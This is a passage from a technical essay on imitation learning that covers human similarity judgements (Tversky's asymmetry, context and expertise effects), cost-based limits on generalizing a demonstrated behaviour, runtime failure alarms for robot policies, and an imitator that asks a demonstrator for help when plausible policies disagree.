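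One objection is that human similarity is not a distance. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, but Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, found that 66 of 69 students preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. When two groups of 77 rated 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders, the ratings were on average higher if the less prominent country came first. The asymmetry also appeared without such wording, when people only had to say whether two briefly shown letters were identical. They wrongly said yes 17.1% of the time when the letter being compared was part of the standard letter, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when the standard letter was part of the one being compared.

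Tversky's explanation treats objects as sets of features:

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The three terms measure the features that a and b share, those that only a has and those that only b has. When people ask how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is greater than β. Suppose an ordinary mug and an odd-looking cup share five features, the mug has three others and the cup has one other, and all the features are equally important. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the cup's similarity to the mug is 3.6 and the mug's similarity to the cup is 2.4. An agent should therefore extend a lesson about the mug to the cup more readily than a lesson about the cup to the mug. A distance between embeddings can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions.

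Symmetry holds when the question has no direction, as when people say how similar two things are to each other, and Tversky still considered it a useful approximation in many other cases. An engineer who wants the asymmetry could keep a symmetric distance and make the response decrease more slowly with distance around typical demonstrations than around unusual ones.

Context is a harder problem, because the other options affect which one people judge most similar. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most like Austria. With Sweden, Poland and Hungary to choose from, 49% said Sweden and 36% Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14% said Sweden and 60% Hungary. The effect also appeared when people ranked all the options, so vote-splitting between similar options cannot fully explain it. Across 20 such sets, the average shift was nine percentage points, so the Austrian example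 is extreme. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found reliable cycles, which no fixed set of distances from the target can reproduce. People judged a target more similar to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A.

Human similarity judgements also depend on the purpose of the comparison. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when told to think about pets. An embedding trained on THINGS averages over many third objects and assigns each pair a single similarity for all purposes. Muttenthaler and colleagues list this failure to account for context as a limitation.

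The best reply is to treat the averaged judgements as a map and let the dimension weights vary with the task. Nosofsky's categorization experiments support this, since one map worked for four tasks once the weights could change. The imitator would get the weights from the demonstrations or from an instruction such as "sort these by who could keep them as pets". Cycles in the judgements would remain, but an imitator has little reason to reproduce them.

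### Whose judgements to use

People also disagree about which things are similar. In the tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, one person matched the majority on only 62% of the triplets from very different categories. Some of this disagreement is indecision about triplets with no good answer, but some is systematic. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which beginners sorted physics problems by surface features, while experts sorted them by underlying principles. An agent that learns to solve physics problems from an expert's solutions would generalize badly if it used a beginner's sense of which problems are alike.

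The most direct approach is to ask the demonstrator, or people with the same training, which cases are similar. That can be expensive, because experts are scarce and a good embedding can take hundreds of answers. Pooling several people's answers would help if people who share a task also judge similarity in the same way. When Bobu and colleagues trained an embedding on nine people's answers, it worked about as well for the tenth person's preferences as an embedding that included that person's own answers. However, they had told everyone which two features mattered, and this produced much of the agreement. For expert tasks, it would take less expert time to start from a large crowd's judgements and ask the expert only about cases where the crowd is likely to be wrong.

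### When things look alike but need different actions

A bird that has been stung by a bumblebee may avoid hoverflies, which are harmless but can look very similar. Carstensen and colleagues use this example to show the downside of generalizing too widely, and it also shows how the two standards differ. Suppose an assistant learns from a park ranger's replies to visitors' photographs. The ranger answers a picture of a bumblebee with "keep back, it can sting" and a picture of a housefly with "it's harmless". Then a visitor sends a picture of a hoverfly.

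Most visitors would say that it looks like the bumblebee. Under the policy similarity metric, by contrast, two photographs are at distance 0 if they need the same reply and 1 if they don't, since nothing follows the reply. With illustrative distances for the human judgements and Nosofsky's rule for choosing between categories, the predictions are:

| Standard | Distance to bumblebee | Distance to housefly | Probability of "keep back" |
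|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors' similarity | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| Same behaviour | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

The standards also differ on the scorpion, which looks nothing like a bumblebee but calls for the same warning. An entomologist, who has learned that hoverflies are flies, might agree with the same-behaviour standard about the hoverfly but would be very unlikely to group a scorpion with a bee.

The engineer could remove the conflict by asking the ranger which two of the three photographs call for the same reply. The ranger would then pair the hoverfly with the housefly. But to answer, the ranger has to work out the right reply to each photograph, and could just as well write it down as another demonstration. The answers would also be useless for another task, such as telling visitors which insects pollinate the flowers. General judgements of similarity are worth collecting because one set can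 serve many tasks, but that generality also means they will sometimes be wrong for a particular task.

The assistant could therefore start from an embedding based on human similarity judgements and correct it using the ranger's replies. A single labelled hoverfly would show that looking like a bumblebee is not enough to warrant the same reply, and further training could then separate the two while leaving most of the embedding unchanged. Until it sees that example, the assistant will give the hoverfly the bumblebee's reply, as most of the visitors would.

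## How far to extend a behaviour and when to stop

If the park assistant says that a stinging insect is harmless, the visitor may get stung, whereas a visitor told to keep back from a hoverfly only misses a closer look. Photographs of the two insects could be equally far from the nearest example, so distance alone cannot determine how far to extend a reply. A similarity measure ranks situations by how well they match the demonstrations, but choosing where to stop requires other information.

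### A limit set by costs

Suppose that a demonstrated behaviour has a probability e^(−d) of being right at distance d, as on Shepard's curve with k = 1. A right act gains G, a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing has a value of zero. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

e^(−d)G − (1 − e^(−d))L > 0

Solving for d gives the limit:

d < ln(1 + G/L)

If G and L are equal, the limit is 0.69, where the behaviour has a 50% chance of being right. If L is nine times G, the limit is 0.11, where the chance is 90%. A robot at distance 0.5 from its nearest demonstration has a 61% chance of being right, so it should try the grasp on a plastic cup but not on a porcelain heirloom. The engineer can use the same similarity measure for both objects and change only the limit.

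The limit also depends on the shape of the curve. With a Gaussian, e^(−d²), the two limits become 0.83 and 0.32, so when a mistake would do a lot of harm, the robot can go about three times as far as with the earlier curve. If the chance of being right levelled off at 0.38, as it did for people's guesses about vegetables and enzymes, an agent with L below about 0.6G should never stop.

Help from a person changes the calculation again. Suppose that a person always gets the task right and that asking costs c, which is less than G. Asking is then worth G − c, and the robot should act alone only if:

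d < −ln(1 − c/(G + L))

When G and L are equal and c is a fifth of G, the limit falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The robot should therefore rely on its own judgement over a narrower range when help is easy to get, even if its mistakes are no worse than before.

### Generalizing and telling cases apart

In *Bound by semanticity*, Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) study how far similarity should extend for a learner that has to tell cases apart as well as generalize. They assume the learner treats everything within a fixed radius of a stimulus as fully similar to it, and everything further away as not similar at all. The learner sees two random stimuli and a probe, and picks the stimulus that seems more similar to the probe, guessing if they seem equal. In the generalization test, the right answer is the stimulus closer to the probe. In the identification test, the probe is identical to one of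 the two stimuli.

Let b be the share of the space that lies within the radius, and suppose it is the same everywhere. In the generalization test, exactly one stimulus falls within the radius of the probe with probability 2b(1 − b), and the learner is then right. Otherwise it guesses. In the identification test, it has to guess only if the wrong stimulus also falls within the radius, which has probability b. The chances of success are therefore:

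- Generalization: 1/2 + b(1 − b)
- Identification: 1 − b/2

Nurisso and colleagues also derive formulas for more than two stimuli, which give the last two columns here:

| Share of space within the radius | Generalization, 2 stimuli | Identification, 2 stimuli | Generalization, 10 stimuli | Identification, 10 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 95% | 54% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 88% | 47% | 38% |
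| 50% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

With two stimuli, a learner generalizes best when the radius covers half the space and identifies stimuli best when the radius is as narrow as possible. With ten stimuli, a radius covering half the space makes the learner poor at both. If the model is right, a policy that must choose among hundreds of demonstrations needs a narrow radius.

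The trade-off between the two scores comes from the cut-off. If the learner could compute an exponential similarity exactly, a steeper decline would improve both. The learner must also answer every time. With two stimuli and a radius that covers half the space, neither stimulus falls within the radius a quarter of the time, and an agent that could ask for help could do that instead of guessing. The best radius in these tests is therefore not the distance at which an imitator should stop.

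The tests in networks partly support the theory. A small network trained to compare 50 points on a circle learned a similarity that fell roughly in a straight line and reached zero at a certain distance, and its scores were close to the formulas for that shape. As training put more weight on evolutionary distance, an image network trained on 200 bird species became better at judging which of two species was the closer relative, and usually worse at recognizing species. Three language models were less accurate at judging which of two people was born closer to a given year when that year was far from both. But when the models had to identify who was born in a particular year, their accuracy fell only slowly as the list grew towards 100 people, perhaps because they matched the written year exactly. The theory predicts a steep fall.

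### What an imitator can do past the limit

A cloned policy always outputs an action, so an engineer has to add the option of not taking that action. The simplest alternative is a safe default, such as holding still, which works for a robot arm over a table but not for a car on a motorway. Asking a person takes longer, but each answer can become a new demonstration. Handing over control to a person suits situations that change too fast for questions, if someone is ready to take over.

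*Curiosity-Diffuser* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the robot moving instead. While a diffusion policy builds its plan, a separate novelty score steers the plan towards behaviour seen in successful training runs. This can correct a drifting plan, but it cannot help much if the policy is following a familiar plan in the wrong situation.

The lookup policy by He and colleagues switches to a safe default when the cosine similarity between the current embedding and the closest stored one falls below a threshold. They tested two thresholds on seven altered scenes in which the cup had not moved. At 0.9, the robot raised an alarm in all seven. At 0.75, it raised an alarm in two and found the right path in the other five, so five of the alarms at 0.9 were unnecessary. They report that the threshold needed careful tuning.

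Conformal prediction is a more systematic way to set a threshold. In its simplest form, an engineer records the highest alarm score in each of n successful runs and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With 19 runs and α = 0.1, k is 18. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm, if it comes from the same conditions as the 19. The method gives no guarantee about missed failures.

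### How well failure alarms work on robots

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built alarms from successful runs alone. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. The best alarm in each test averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, but these figures are somewhat optimistic because the best alarm was chosen after seeing the results. In simulation, distance to clusters of training embeddings was never the most accurate alarm, and learned measures of novelty usually did better.

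On the real robots, alarm thresholds set in familiar conditions often failed in new ones, such as when the towel was crumpled or a different colour. Many of the alarms flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues could reduce these false alarms by recalibrating on successful runs in the new conditions, but a robot has no such runs when it first encounters a new situation.

An unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure, so Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raise an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are unusually uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy instead of variance, because a policy that can go round an obstacle on either side may produce two very different plans that are both good.

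*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm if either of two signals is high. The first is how far the policy's last-layer features are from those in training, with more weight on directions in which the training features varied little. The second, plan disagreement, is how much successive plans differ for the same moments. With one robot model, plan disagreement scored 0.97 out of 1 on a cup task and 0.83 on a drawer task, while feature distance scored 0.78 and 0.90. The combined alarm scored 0.93 and 0.91, so it was more consistent than either signal, though plan disagreement alone did better on the cup task.

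Whether to require both signals or accept either one depends on how harmful it is to miss a failure compared with wrongly flagging a success. If each signal catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes, and their errors are independent, requiring both catches 64% of failures and wrongly flags 4% of successes, while accepting either catches 96% and wrongly flags 36%.

The most detailed figures come from Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They trained a small network to predict failure from a robot model's internal activations, using only the part of each failed run before the mistake became apparent. The table averages 14 repetitions of the experiment on simulated tasks. Across these repetitions, they held out ten different sets of new tasks. A failure counts as caught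 only if the alarm came no later than the mistake.

| Target for false alarms | Familiar tasks: failures caught | Familiar tasks: false alarms | New tasks: failures caught | New tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 9% | 35% | 16% |
| 20% | 73% | 19% | 62% | 37% |
| 30% | 83% | 29% | 77% | 57% |

The false-alarm rates were close to their targets on familiar tasks but well above them on new tasks, where the alarm also caught fewer failures. Podolinsky and colleagues also tried a stricter calibration that requires a minimum detection rate and sets no threshold if the data cannot support one. At the 20% target, it set a threshold in seven of the 14 repetitions. In those seven, the false-alarm rate on new tasks averaged 16%, but the alarm caught only 37% of failures in time.

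More than half of the simulated runs failed, which made alarms more likely to be right. For a robot that fails on 5% of new tasks, the rates in the middle row would give about 12 alarms for every timely warning of a real failure. That may be acceptable if an alarm causes a two-second pause, but not if an engineer has to walk across the building each time.

### New situations that look familiar to the policy

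A distance alarm can only detect differences that the embedding records. If a policy matches situations by camera view and its embedding hardly represents the object, a new object under a familiar view will seem familiar. This will lead the policy to choose the wrong action and also keep the alarm from going off. A distance alarm can also go off needlessly. In the small network that learned to grasp mugs, colour ended up having no effect on the output but was still recorded in the embedding, so a change of colour alone would set off the alarm.

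Podolinsky and colleagues found that such alarms can transfer badly. They scored each alarm from 0 to 100 by how many failures it caught in time at false-alarm rates up to 40%. An alarm that went off at random would score about 20 at most. One alarm used the distances from the current embedding to embeddings from successful and failed training runs. It scored 71 on familiar tasks and 16 on tasks that needed a skill absent from its training data. Their trained network scored 68 and 39 with the same embeddings, so the embeddings must have contained some useful information that the distance alarm missed. On a real robot arm, the trained network scored only 48 on familiar tasks and 26 on new ones.

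Disagreement between plans provides some further information, but the plans come from the same policy, so they can agree and still be wrong. A copycat car that keeps braking at a green light makes consistent plans, and a diffusion policy may replay a stored path with high confidence when shown a picture of a cat. In the same tests with new skills, three alarms based on the policy's actions scored between 14 and 22.

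A separate model could have different blind spots. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses a world model, which learns how observations normally develop, to detect when the robot's recent observations and actions depart from successful execution. Other monitors pass the camera images to a vision-language model. The one tested in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) classifies at each step whether the robot is in a failure state. Römer and colleagues object that such monitors detect an error only after it has happened. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, found that simple probes of a robot model's own activations detected failures at least as well as vision-language monitors.

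That comparison favours internal signals if an engineer can use only one signal. It does not show which signal to add second, because a signal with lower overall accuracy may still catch the failures that the internal one misses. To choose a second signal, an engineer should collect those missed failures and count how many each candidate catches.

A new sensor may help more than another network. The robot that missed a mug and carried on to the rack with an empty gripper could have detected the mistake from the force on its fingers. Xu and colleagues suggest adding sound and touch for similar reasons. If wet glue on a handle doesn't show in the camera image, no analysis of that image will reveal it, but the person who repaired the mug could tell the robot.

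### Deferring when plausible demonstrators disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, decide when to ask without measuring distance at all. Their imitator starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight. At every step, it does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
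2. It ranks the candidates by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and those above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

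Suppose the kitchen robot has two equally likely candidates, one that matches objects by shape and one that matches them by colour. Each gives one grasp a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. For the red mug, both give 0.95 to the handle, so the lowest probabilities for the two grasps are 0.95 and 0.05. These add up to 1, so the robot never asks. For the blue mug, the candidates give 0.95 to different grasps, so the lowest probability for each grasp is 0.05. These add up to 0.1, so the robot asks the other 90% of the time.

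If the demonstrator then grasps the blue mug by the handle, the weight of the colour candidate falls from 0.5 to 0.05. With α = 0.1, the robot drops that candidate and starts handling blue mugs on its own. With α = 0.01, it would need a second such answer before doing so. A smaller α makes the robot more cautious, which suits tasks where mistakes are more serious.

The guarantees depend on w, the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, which must be on the list. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never drops the true policy. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then:

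E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A|(24/w + 12)/α³

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the questions may never stop. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, as long as the true policy stays on the list, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the imitator in control. This holds even if the environment never resets, so the imitator doesn't need to crash cars to learn. The result requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

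The bound on questions is very loose. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, it is about 4.8 trillion. In a simulation, the imitator asked far fewer. It recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency and had 531,441 candidate policies. Over 32,768 steps, it asked an average of about 487 questions, or one for roughly 4% of the recommendations it had to make. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

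Supplying the candidates is harder. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a real demonstrator will rarely match any policy on the list exactly, and they offer no general way to estimate w, which an engineer needs to choose α. If none of the candidates takes wet glue into account, they will agree on the handle and the robot won't ask for help. An engineer could approximate the list with several neural networks, but networks fine-tuned from the same starting weights may miss the same things. Networks with different earlier training or different sensors would be more likely to disagree when the robot needs help.
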